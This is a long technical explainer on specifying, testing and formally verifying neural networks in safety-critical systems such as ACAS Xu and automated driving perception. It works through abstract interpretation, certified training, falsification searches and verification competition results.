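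The third step matters most, and Salay and Czarnecki test it by trying to write the rules. Their sufficient condition, which should pick out only pedestrians, requires two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing. Someone in a wheelchair or half hidden behind a parked car doesn't meet it. Their necessary condition, which should hold for every pedestrian, is a height below 8 feet. In 2017 Salay and colleagues had used 9 feet. The tallest man on record was 8 feet 11 inches, so even this simple rule is hard to get exactly right. The sufficient condition also has what Salay and Czarnecki call a grounding problem, because a program applying it must find legs and arms in an array of pixels, and nobody has a complete definition of those either.

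One objection is that a complete specification can be wrong too. Spanfelner and colleagues give the example of an airbag that opens when acceleration in a certain direction exceeds a threshold, a rule that defines an output for every input. In one court case, a pothole caused the same acceleration as a crash, the airbag opened as specified, and an accident followed. Spanfelner and colleagues reply that engineers can study how acceleration relates to crashes before they design the airbag, and that the ambiguous range is small. Engineers who have only examples cannot judge beforehand how much the examples leave out. This is a good reply, but it implies that a rule and a set of examples differ only in degree.

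Whether a complete specification exists depends more on the task than on the technology. A hand-written pedestrian detector would not have one either, while a neural network with a well-defined task can. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that nobody can fully verify perception and that tests of it remain incomplete. Engineers have to assess other functions one by one.

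### Functions that engineers can specify

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype replaced a 2-gigabyte lookup table with 45 small neural networks. Each network has five inputs with a clear physical meaning: the distance ρ to the other aircraft in feet, the angle θ at which it appears, its relative heading ψ (both in radians), and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft in feet per second. The network scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

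Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with a solver. Their third property covers an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
⇒ score(clear of conflict) > lowest score of the other four advisories

Under this property, the network must not advise the aircraft to carry on as before. Katz and colleagues proved that the property holds for all 42 networks to which it applies. At those speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second, so the property covers only the last moment of an encounter.

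A property is easy to get wrong, even for a network with five inputs. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour is acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The fault was therefore in the property. A violation of the eighth property did reveal a faulty network, whose advice differed from the lookup table's, as simulations had already shown. Engineers could settle such questions for ACAS Xu by checking the table, but no such table exists for recognising pedestrians.

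The ten properties also do not specify collision avoidance, because each concerns a single advisory and a collision results from a series of them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft and found that the combination is unsafe.

Cars also contain functions of this kind. The battery charge estimator is one, since its output is a physical quantity that engineers can measure. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes another, a network that estimates how much fuel was injected into an engine. The network, a joint project of Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch, has only 32 hidden neurons because it must fit on the engine controller.

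The requirement concerns noise in two sensors. Based on the noise they observed, Wong and colleagues allowed errors of 1% in each reading of the first sensor and 0.1% in the second. They then computed how large the relative error |f(z) − y| / |y| can become, where y is the true amount of fuel and z is any reading within those limits. The table shows averages over 1,000 test examples:

| Training | Error without added noise | Error with the worst possible noise |
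|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 45.6% |
| Aimed at robustness | 10.8% | 16.5% |

An engine designer can use these figures to decide whether a much smaller worst-case error is worth lower accuracy in normal operation. The guarantee covers only noise around the 1,000 recorded examples, and it limits the average error, so the error on a single example can be larger.

### Partial specifications for perception

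For perception, Salay and Czarnecki propose that teams write the strongest partial specification they can. They define it as a constraint, in a formal language, that every pair of input and output must satisfy. The main types are:

| Type | Formal statement | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | If ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ, then class(x′) = class(x) | Slight noise in the pixels does not turn "pedestrian" into "road" | Whether the answer for x is right |
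| Monotonicity | If a ≤ b, then f(a) ≥ f(b) | As the same car fills more of the image, its estimated distance does not grow | How large the distance is |
| Bounds | l ≤ f(x) ≤ u | An estimated distance is never negative | Which value within the bounds is right |
| Invariance | F(g(x)) = F(x) | Moving the picture one pixel to the right does not change the classification | Whether the classification is right |
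| Equivariance | F(g(x)) = g′(F(x)) | Moving the picture ten pixels also moves the box around the pedestrian ten pixels | Whether there should be a box |

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single input, such as one pixel value, and g is a change to the image. Pal and colleagues also use monotonicity outside perception, for a network that predicts a turbine engine's remaining life. The predicted life should fall as the engine wears.

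Most research with network verifiers concerns robustness, according to *Vehicle* (2022), which describes a tool that connects such verifiers to theorem provers. But a robust network can be useless. For example, a detector that always answers "no pedestrian" satisfies the robustness property for every image and every δ.

The small example network shows a less extreme case. With the faulty weight of 1.02, its output at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 is −0.02, although the requirement is y ≥ 0. If each input changes by at most 0.01 and stays within its permitted range, y remains between −0.02 and 0.0002. The network would therefore pass a robustness requirement that lets y vary by 0.05 and still be wrong at the point the engineers chose, because robustness limits how much the outputs differ from each other, not how much they differ from the correct value.

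The distance δ is also hard to choose. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one ACAS Xu network. At the first, a change of 0.05 could alter the advisory but a change of 0.025 could not. At the second, even a change of 0.1 could not alter it. They conclude that engineers will have to set a threshold for each point. For images, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) note in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a δ large enough to include the night-time version of a daylight picture also includes pictures that no camera could take. In *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan question whether robustness around individual points supports any safety claim, since nobody can list all future inputs.

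Invariance under changes such as snow or dusk is more relevant to driving, but the specification must limit how large the changes can be. "Snow does not change the classification" is false once there is enough snow to hide the pedestrian.

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) divides the requirement to detect pedestrians into two parts. A concept specification lists what the car has to perceive, such as a pedestrian's pose and movement, and what may affect perception, such as clothing, lighting and occlusion. A performance specification sets the detection range, the permitted uncertainty and the timing for each scenario. A team still has no definition of a pedestrian, but it knows which cases its dataset needs and how well the network must perform.

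### Attempts since 2025

Traffic law is an obvious source of requirements because experts have already written it down. Virginia's driving code has 207 numbered sections, and earlier researchers judged that 114 of them apply to automated driving. They translated six of these by hand into temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that automates the translation. In preparation, a language model drew up a vocabulary of 352 basic statements from the 114 sections.

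This could save a lot of work on requirements for the car's behaviour, but it doesn't solve the grounding problem. A formula requiring the car to stop for a pedestrian on a crossing is useful only if the car can detect one. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, covers methods that build traffic rules and physical laws into the training of perception networks. These methods may make violations rarer, but they also start from symbols such as "pedestrian on a crossing".

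*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes stating requirements over embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents its input. It starts from the premise that writing formal specifications over such representations remains an open challenge, much as Spanfelner and colleagues had argued for camera images more than a decade earlier.

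Specifications can also go out of date. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), practitioners in the car industry describe a "semantic drift" in which the written requirements no longer match what the network has learned to do. A new camera can also make requirements outdated by changing the resolution, range or field of view they assume. A team that verifies against an outdated specification may then find no faults, even though the specification describes the wrong function.

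### Requirements-based tests and the error rate

A requirements-based test needs a test oracle, which the 2023 final draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469 defines as the source of information for deciding whether a test has passed. The requirement is the oracle for ordinary code, but a perception network's oracle is usually a label that a person gave to the image.

A partial specification can serve as a test oracle without labels. A tester can shift an image by one pixel, run the network on both versions and report a failure if the answers differ, without knowing which answer is right. Salay and Czarnecki also suggest generating test images from the conditions, for example images of objects taller than 8 feet, which the network must not classify as pedestrians. Such tests take little effort, but they check only what the partial specification covers, so the one-pixel test passes if the network misses the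 same pedestrian in both versions.

Labels cover more, but then the error rate becomes a problem. If a network classifies 99% of 10,000 test images correctly, its developers have 100 known software failures to assess under Part 6. A network with frozen weights normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, so the 1% only measures how often images it misclassifies occur in the test set.

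The developers can add the 100 images to the training data, but the retrained network may fail on images that the old one got right. They also need new test images, because the 100 no longer provide independent evidence.

A team can avoid this conflict by putting the rate into the requirement, as in the stop sign example, where the network must detect the sign in 95% of frames. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives a reason to include the rate, using the example of a car that must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and place the person to within 1 metre along the road. No current perception system can do this "with probability 1", so every candidate would fail an absolute requirement.

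When the requirement is a rate, a single missed pedestrian no longer violates it. This makes the requirement achievable, but it can hide a systematic fault, such as missing every wheelchair user. Teams therefore need to set a separate rate for each important group, just as they need to check labels separately for each group, and should still examine individual failures for a common cause.

Engineers can write such requirements formally. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) extends FRET, a tool that translates restricted English into logic, to statements about probabilities. In a case study of an aircraft perception system, most of the requirements were probabilistic. Checking that the formulas matched the industrial partner's intent took about 30 hours of discussion over several months. A correct formula specifies the required rate,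 but the team still has to show that its test images represent the conditions in which the system will operate.

### Semi-formal verification as a search for failures

For semi-formal verification, Salay and Czarnecki recommend falsification, which means searching efficiently for inputs that produce a wrong output. It suits perception because the search can use a requirement on the whole car. "Stay in the lane" is easy to state and measure in a simulator, even if nobody can specify what lane markings look like in every image. A typical search works like this:

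1. Engineers express the requirement as a margin that is negative when the car violates it, such as the smallest gap between the car and the edge of its lane.
2. They choose what the search may vary, such as the density of fog or the height of the sun.
3. The simulator runs a drive and computes the margin.
4. The search program changes the conditions in a direction likely to reduce the margin, and repeats the drive until the margin is negative or time runs out.

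A negative margin gives engineers a specific failure they can replay. For the faulty example network, the margin is y. A search that starts at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.25 and always moves in the direction in which y falls fastest will lower x2 to 0 almost at once, where y is about −0.01. 100 random tests would probably have missed the fault.

If the same search starts at x1 = 0.25 and x2 = 0.5, it finds no violation, even though the network is just as faulty. The second neuron is inactive there, so y = x1 + x2, and the search lowers both inputs until it reaches (0, 0). At that point y is exactly 0, which meets the requirement, and the slope that the search has been following does not lead it along the edge where the violations are.

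The fuel injection network shows the same effect on real data. With ordinary training, random sensor noise raised the mean error to 8.8%. A ten-step search found noise that raised it to 43.9%. Wong and colleagues could compute the exact worst case, 45.6%, because the network is small. If the requirement had been a mean error of at most 45%, the search would have missed the violation.

### A search across fog, night and low sun

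Ghalan and colleagues combined a search with formal bounds in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained small networks to steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 at 20 miles per hour on two roads, a highway and an urban arterial. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions only and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

The requirement was that the car stay in its lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. A constant steering error Δδ moves a car with speed v and wheelbase L sideways by about

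v²·T²·Δδ / (2L)

after T seconds. With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, the car uses up the 0.668 metres if the error is about 0.84 degrees. Ghalan and colleagues took this as the limit for the average steering error along the road. They had chosen T by observing when cars began to leave the lane on the highway, so the agreement they later found there between calculation and driving is not fully independent evidence.

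To vary the conditions, they took a clear and a degraded image from the same position and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_degraded − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

They then looked for the strength s with the largest average steering error. On the highway, no intermediate strength was worse than the full condition. On the arterial, the network trained only in clear conditions gave these results, with the error as a multiple of the limit:

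| Condition | Error at full strength | Worst strength | Error at that strength | Simulated laps at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | s = 0.41 | 1.01 | Left the lane every time |
| Low sun | 0.37 | s = 0.60 | 1.87 | Left the lane every time |

A team that calculated the error only at full strength would have approved the network in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases, and that these failures explain why the car left its lane. The second conclusion is doubtful, because the laps used full-strength fog and low sun, for which the calculated error was within the limit. The calculation therefore missed failures that ordinary simulated driving found. One reason may be that it averaged the error along the whole road, which can hide a large error on a single bend.

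The intermediate failures also might not occur on a road. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven at those strengths, and an equal blend of a clear and a foggy picture may not look like light fog. They had earlier rejected a mathematical fog model that reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, because the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog.

The network trained in all four conditions stayed in its lane on the arterial in fog and at night, and the search found no single strength of either condition at which the error exceeded the limit. But when Ghalan and colleagues let the strength differ between the 133 positions they checked along the road, the error reached 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. The first search could not find these cases because it only considered conditions that stay the same for the whole lap. Such abrupt changes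 are unlikely at night but can occur in fog, which comes in patches.

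## How far does abstract interpretation reach?

Abstract interpretation computes with sets of values, so a single run covers every input in a range. A search for failures tries one combination of conditions at a time, so it can always miss a failure. ISO 26262 lists abstract interpretation as a method for code, but the same calculation works on a trained neural network. In both cases, the computed sets are usually too large, so the method often fails to prove things that are true.

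### False alarms in ordinary code

Suppose a function receives a sensor reading between 0 and 1,023, divides it by 4, rounds down, and uses the result to pick an entry from a table of 256. An analyser starts with the interval from 0 to 1,023 and computes that the result lies between 0 and 255. This proves that the function never reads outside the table. Three such readings can be combined in more than a billion ways, but the analyser can represent all the combinations with three intervals.

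Some sets do not fit an interval well:

```c
float gain = reversed ? -1.0f : 1.0f;
float t = 10.0f / gain;
```

The variable "gain" is either −1 or 1. The smallest interval containing both values also contains 0, so when the program divides by "gain", the analyser warns of a division by zero that cannot happen. It could follow the two cases separately, but a program with 30 such choices has over a billion cases. Loops cause a similar loss of precision, because the analyser merges the values from all passes into one set.

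No tool can be exact for every program, so its designers have to choose in which direction it errs. A sound analyser errs only by making its sets too large. If it raises no alarm, faults of the kind it checks for cannot occur, but an alarm may be false, so an engineer has to check it. Many static analysers instead miss some faults.

Inference code is fairly easy to analyse by abstract interpretation. In the repaired C function for the example network, the loop counter is always 0 or 1, so an analyser can prove that the program never writes beyond the end of the array h. If the code contains the weights as constants, the analyser can also compute bounds on the output, using the same arithmetic that a network verifier applies to the trained model.

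### Intervals on the example network

For a weighted sum, a tool gets the lowest value by combining the lowest inputs for positive weights with the highest inputs for negative ones. The highest value comes from the opposite choice. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0. For y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the steps are:

1. Both inputs lie in [0, 1].
2. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2], and x1 − x2 lies in [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1].
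3. After ReLU, the first neuron's output lies in [0, 2] and the second's in [0, 1].
4. The output y lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

The lower bound is −1, so intervals do not prove the requirement y ≥ 0, although it is true. For y to be −1, the first neuron would have to output 0, which happens only at x1 = x2 = 0, and the second would have to output 1, which happens only at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. No input meets both conditions, but intervals do not record that both neurons receive the same inputs.

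### Straight lines instead of intervals

A tool can preserve that connection by bounding each neuron with a formula in the inputs. The first neuron's sum is never negative, so its output is exactly x1 + x2. The second neuron's sum z ranges from −1 to 1, and ReLU has a bend at 0. Over this range, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line between its two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

For a general range from l to u, with l below 0 and u above it, the line is u·(z − l)/(u − l). Putting z = x1 − x2 into the first formula gives

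y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5.

The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = x2 = 0, where it is −0.5. This halves the error, but it still doesn't prove that y ≥ 0. At x1 = x2 = 0, z is 0, so ReLU gives 0 and the line gives 0.5, which accounts for all of the remaining error.

Neither bound helps much in finding a real fault. The faulty network with the weight of 1.02 has a true minimum of −0.02, but intervals give a bound of −1.02 and the line gives about −0.505. An engineer who saw −0.5 for one network and −0.505 for another could not tell that only the second was faulty.

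### Zonotopes, DeepPoly and CROWN

AI2, a tool from ETH Zurich, brought abstract interpretation to neural networks in 2018 and could use zonotopes. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. The inputs of the example become

x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2.

Shared unknowns cancel, so x1 − x1 is exactly 0, whereas intervals would give [−1, 1]. A ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive adds a new unknown, here e3, to cover the error. The second neuron's output becomes 0.25 + 0.25·e1 − 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e3, so y = 0.75 + 0.25·e1 + 0.75·e2 − 0.25·e3, and its lowest value is again −0.5.

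DeepPoly and CROWN bound each neuron's output with one line above and one below, then substitute these lines backwards through the layers until only the network's inputs remain. The calculation with (z + 1)/2 did this for a single layer. The lower line can pass through the origin with any slope from 0 to 1, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to improve the final bound. Adjusting them would not help in the example, which needs only the second neuron's upper line because it subtracts that neuron.

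These methods bound ReLU using only the sum z. Tjandraatmadja and Anderson (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, use the separate inputs that make up the sum. Since x2 is never negative, ReLU(x1 − x2) cannot exceed x1, and so

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − x1 = x2 ≥ 0.

This proves the requirement. For the faulty network, the same reasoning gives −0.02, which is the true minimum. Tjandraatmadja and Anderson report that their method verifies significantly more properties than similar algorithms for a modest increase in computation.

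| Method | What the tool stores for each neuron | Lower bound on y | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lowest and highest value | −1 | About two runs of the network |
| Zonotopes | A centre and multiples of shared unknowns | −0.5 | Grows with the number of unknowns, and each possible bend adds one |
| DeepPoly, CROWN | One line above and one below | −0.5 | Grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, because the tool traces each layer back to the input |
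| Tjandraatmadja and Anderson | Several upper bounds in terms of the neuron's inputs | 0 | Somewhat more than one line above and below |

### Wider regions and deeper networks

All these bounds improve when the input region shrinks. Suppose each input may differ from 0.5 by at most r. The lowest value of y is then:

- 1 − 2r in reality;
- at least 1 − 3r according to the upper line;
- at least 1 − 4r according to intervals.

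Intervals therefore prove y ≥ 0 for r up to 0.25, and the line method for r up to 1/3. The property actually holds up to r = 0.5, where the region fills the whole square. A small region can also avoid the bend. For instance, within 0.1 of x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.2, x1 always exceeds x2, so the second neuron is always active and the line method is exact.

Depth, by contrast, makes interval bounds looser. For example, if one layer turns a and b into a + b and a − b, and a second layer does the same to the results, the two layers together produce 2a and 2b. When a and b lie in [−1, 1], the true range of each output is [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4]. After 20 such layers, the computed intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

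Zonotopes and linear bounds handle weighted sums exactly and lose precision only at the bend in each ReLU. These losses accumulate across layers. If the computed range of one layer is too wide, more neurons in the next layer have computed input ranges that include the bend, and the upper bound for each of these neurons lies further from the true function. For a weighted sum between −a and a, the gap between the upper bound and the ReLU at zero is a/2.

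### What no convex relaxation can do

Intervals, zonotopes and pairs of lines all describe convex sets, which contain every point between any two of their points. A convex relaxation replaces a network's true behaviour with a larger convex set. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that convex relaxations have a limit that more computation cannot remove.

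In one example from Mao and colleagues, a layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). A convex set that contains the first two points must also contain (1, 1), their midpoint. The later layers would turn (1, 1) into 0, so no method that relaxes one layer at a time can prove a lower bound above 0, although the network's true minimum is 1. Larger output weights can make this error arbitrarily large. The same limit applies when a method treats all neurons of a layer together, or even several layers at once, unless it treats the whole network at once. Mao and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

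A verifier can get around the limit by splitting the problem into cases, or engineers can rewrite the network. Mao and colleagues show that every ReLU network has an equivalent version for which a strong enough relaxation gives exact bounds. But their construction uses the bounds that the engineers wanted to compute, so it isn't practical in general.

If the requirement is a simple limit on the output, though, it already gives the bound. In the example network, engineers could add a ReLU after y. This would not change the correct network's output, since y is never negative, and they could then prove y ≥ 0 even with intervals. In the faulty network, the ReLU would raise the output of −0.02 to 0. When engineers can build a requirement into the network this way, they probably should do so before trying to prove it.

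The theorem concerns the worst case, and relaxations do better on many real networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting into cases. In the main part of the competition, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. The gap varied greatly between networks. SuperSimple proved 120 properties to the winner's 121 for a set of malware classifiers, but only 54 to the winner's 139 for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. The overall share, 27%, understates what simple bounds can do, because the organisers of some image benchmarks had removed properties that plain CROWN could prove.

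### Training a network to suit the bounds

Instead of improving the bounds, developers can train a network for which loose bounds are good enough. This is called certified training. In its simplest form, it works like this for an image classifier:

1. For each training image, the program allows every pixel value to change by up to ε and computes an interval for the score of each class.
2. It takes the worst combination that the intervals permit, namely the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for the others.
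3. It computes the loss from these scores and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The example network shows why accuracy suffers. Its interval bound is −1 because the second neuron has an output weight of −1. Training that rewarded a higher bound would push this weight towards 0. At 0, interval analysis would prove that y ≥ 0, but the network would compute x1 + x2, which is 1 instead of 0 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

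Surprisingly, intervals work better for this purpose than tighter bounds. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes their success to a smoother loss, which makes it easier for the training program to find good weights. Intervals alone make the network too cautious, however, so newer methods mix two losses. One common version is

L = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_interval.

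L_attack is the loss for an altered image that a search program finds. The search may miss the worst image, so this term tends to be too low, while the interval term is too high. The developers choose α, between 0 and 1, to balance the two terms.

Training only against attacks (α = 0) produces networks that resist attacks but are very hard to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained one that classified 88.67% of test images correctly, and 72.41% under a standard set of attacks. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 10 images for up to 1,000 seconds each, and it proved robustness for none of them. Melis and colleagues and De Palma both use such a network as a "teacher" that a second, verifiable network is trained to imitate.

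The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the classification stays correct under every permitted change. The table gives results for changes of up to 2 and up to 8 steps in each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255. All the networks have seven layers.

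| Training | Ordinary, 2 steps | Certified, 2 steps | Ordinary, 8 steps | Certified, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only, as listed by Melis and colleagues | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| Mixed loss with a teacher, De Palma | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| Mixed loss with a teacher, Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| Mixed loss, Ladner and colleagues | 83.54% | 66.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% |

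Mixed losses have clearly helped for changes of 2 steps. For 8 steps, they have raised ordinary accuracy but hardly changed certified accuracy. SortNet, a network with a special architecture, reaches a higher certified accuracy for 8 steps, at 40.39%.

The mixed methods also depart from the original idea that simple bounds are enough, because their certified figures rely on verifiers that split the problem into cases. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the test images for the network with 66.04% certified accuracy, so the true share of robust images may be somewhat higher. A wider version of the same network reached an ordinary accuracy of 85.37%, but its certified accuracy fell to 60.28% because the verifier timed out on 14.33% of the images.

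Accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma reports 28.62% ordinary accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy, for pixel changes of only 1 step. A car's camera produces far larger images, and that accuracy would be too low for a deployed detector.

For a small network in a car, the increase in normal error from robustness training may be acceptable. In the fuel injection network, this training reduced the worst error under sensor noise by far more than it raised the normal error.

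### What a car maker gets

A certified accuracy of 66% means that for 66% of a fixed set of photographs, the network's answer is correct and stays correct under slight changes to the pixels. It does not mean that a car would recognise objects correctly on 66% of its journeys. Each proof covers one test photograph and a small region of similar images around it, and a new camera frame will almost never fall inside any of these regions.

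A car could compute intervals for each new frame as it drives, which would take only about two extra runs of the network. If the intervals were tight enough, they would show that slight noise could not change the network's answer, but not that the answer was right, because a new frame has no label.

Abstract interpretation can show more for functions with a few physical inputs, since a set of regions can cover all the conditions in which the function operates. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a French tool, as based on abstract interpretation with zonotopes. PyRAT splits a problem into cases when its first bounds are too loose. In the 2026 competition, it settled all 186 problems for the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each. The first property took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds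 per network. For a network in an adaptive cruise control system, PyRAT settled 49 of 50 problems, with 32 proofs and 17 counterexamples, within a limit of about 100 seconds each. CORA, another tool that uses zonotopes, can also track a controller's behaviour over time, for example to check whether a car keeps a safe distance.

Camera networks gave mixed results in the same competition. One was a simplified version of the object detector YOLO for 52 by 52 pixel images. The tools tried to prove that at least one box still identifies the same object after small changes to the image. PyRAT proved this in 50 of 72 cases, and SuperSimple in 8.

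No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 problems on three traffic sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, within a limit of 480 seconds per problem. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of them, so the main reason was that small changes really did make the networks misread the sign, not that the bounds were loose. To save memory and energy, these classifiers round most of their weights to −1 or 1, which may make them less robust.

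Another benchmark comes closer to a requirement that a safety engineer might write. One network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second estimates the distance from the image. The tools analyse both as a single network with five inputs: the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. The tools check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance throughout a small range of inputs. PyRAT proved that it does in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 11. These proofs are about distances and surroundings instead of pixel values, but they cover only images that the first network can generate. Someone would still have to show that those images resemble real roads.

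## How large a network can be formally verified?

When a verifier's bounds are too loose, it can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. A complete verifier can keep splitting until it proves the property or finds a counterexample, though this may take too long to be practical. In 2026, complete verifiers proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but most of them could prove nothing about a drone controller with 275 parameters, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to what engineers can verify.

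### Splitting the example network

For the example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), straight-line bounds prove only that y ≥ −0.5. The uncertainty comes from the second neuron, whose sum z = x1 − x2 can be positive or negative. A complete verifier splits on the sign of z, giving the same two cases as the proof by hand: y = 2·x2 if z ≥ 0, and y = x1 + x2 if z ≤ 0. Both formulas are exact and never negative, so the bounds now prove y ≥ 0. In the faulty network with the weight of 1.02, the verifier finds the violation in the first case and reports x1 = 1, x2 = 0 as a counterexample.

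Sometimes the tool also has to use the condition that defines the case. For example, to prove that the correct network satisfies y ≤ 2·x2 in the second case, the tool must show that 2·x2 − (x1 + x2) = x2 − x1 is never negative. This difference can be as low as −1 over the whole square, but the condition z ≤ 0 excludes the inputs where it is negative. The tool therefore adds β·z for some β ≥ 0, which cannot raise the value because z ≤ 0. With β = 1, the sum is (x2 − x1) + (x1 − x2) = 0, so the lower bound is 0 and the property holds. This is the β in the name of α,β-CROWN, currently the most successful verifier.

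### Why the cases multiply

A neuron is undecided if its sum can have either sign within the input region. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so n of them can give up to 2ⁿ cases. With 30 undecided neurons there can be about a billion cases, and with 300 about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Usually far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off neurons can occur in a network with 300 ReLU neurons. If the network has two inputs and one layer, each neuron switches between on and off along a straight line in the input plane. n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, each with one combination, so 300 neurons give at most 45,151 combinations. With five inputs the limit is about 20 billion, and with 300 or more inputs all 2³⁰⁰ combinations are possible. A verifier also stops splitting a case once its bounds are good enough.

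Still, finding out whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. Their proof converts 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. One conversion works like this:

1. Represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
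2. For the clause "a or b or not c", add a neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true.
3. Let y1 be 1 minus the sum of these outputs, so that y1 ≥ 1 only if every clause is true.
4. For each variable x, compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let y2 be the sum of these values.
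5. Ask the verifier whether any input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0.

Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Computer scientists have looked for a fast way to solve 3-SAT for decades, and most doubt that one exists.

This result is about the worst case, and many problems that look hard are manageable. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them, although 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of values.

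### From Reluplex to GPUs

Early complete verifiers used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*). An SMT solver determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. To check that y ≥ 0, engineers give it the network's equations and the constraint y < 0. If there is no solution, the requirement holds.

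Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. It first ignores the link between each neuron's sum and its output, finds values that satisfy the other constraints, and repairs the neurons whose values do not match. It splits a neuron into two cases only when repeated repairs fail. Katz and colleagues tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each. Run times ranged from seconds to days, and it did not finish some problems. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within 116 seconds each. One of the hardest took α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds. Some of this improvement is due to faster hardware.

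Engineers can also write the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The second neuron of the example, with sum z between −1 and 1 and output h, becomes

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ δ, h ≤ z + 1 − δ, where δ is 0 or 1.

If δ = 1, these constraints force h = z, and if δ = 0, they force h = 0. A general-purpose optimiser can then search for the lowest possible y. If the optimiser lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two constraints gives h ≤ (z + 1)/2. This is the same straight-line bound on ReLU as in abstract interpretation.

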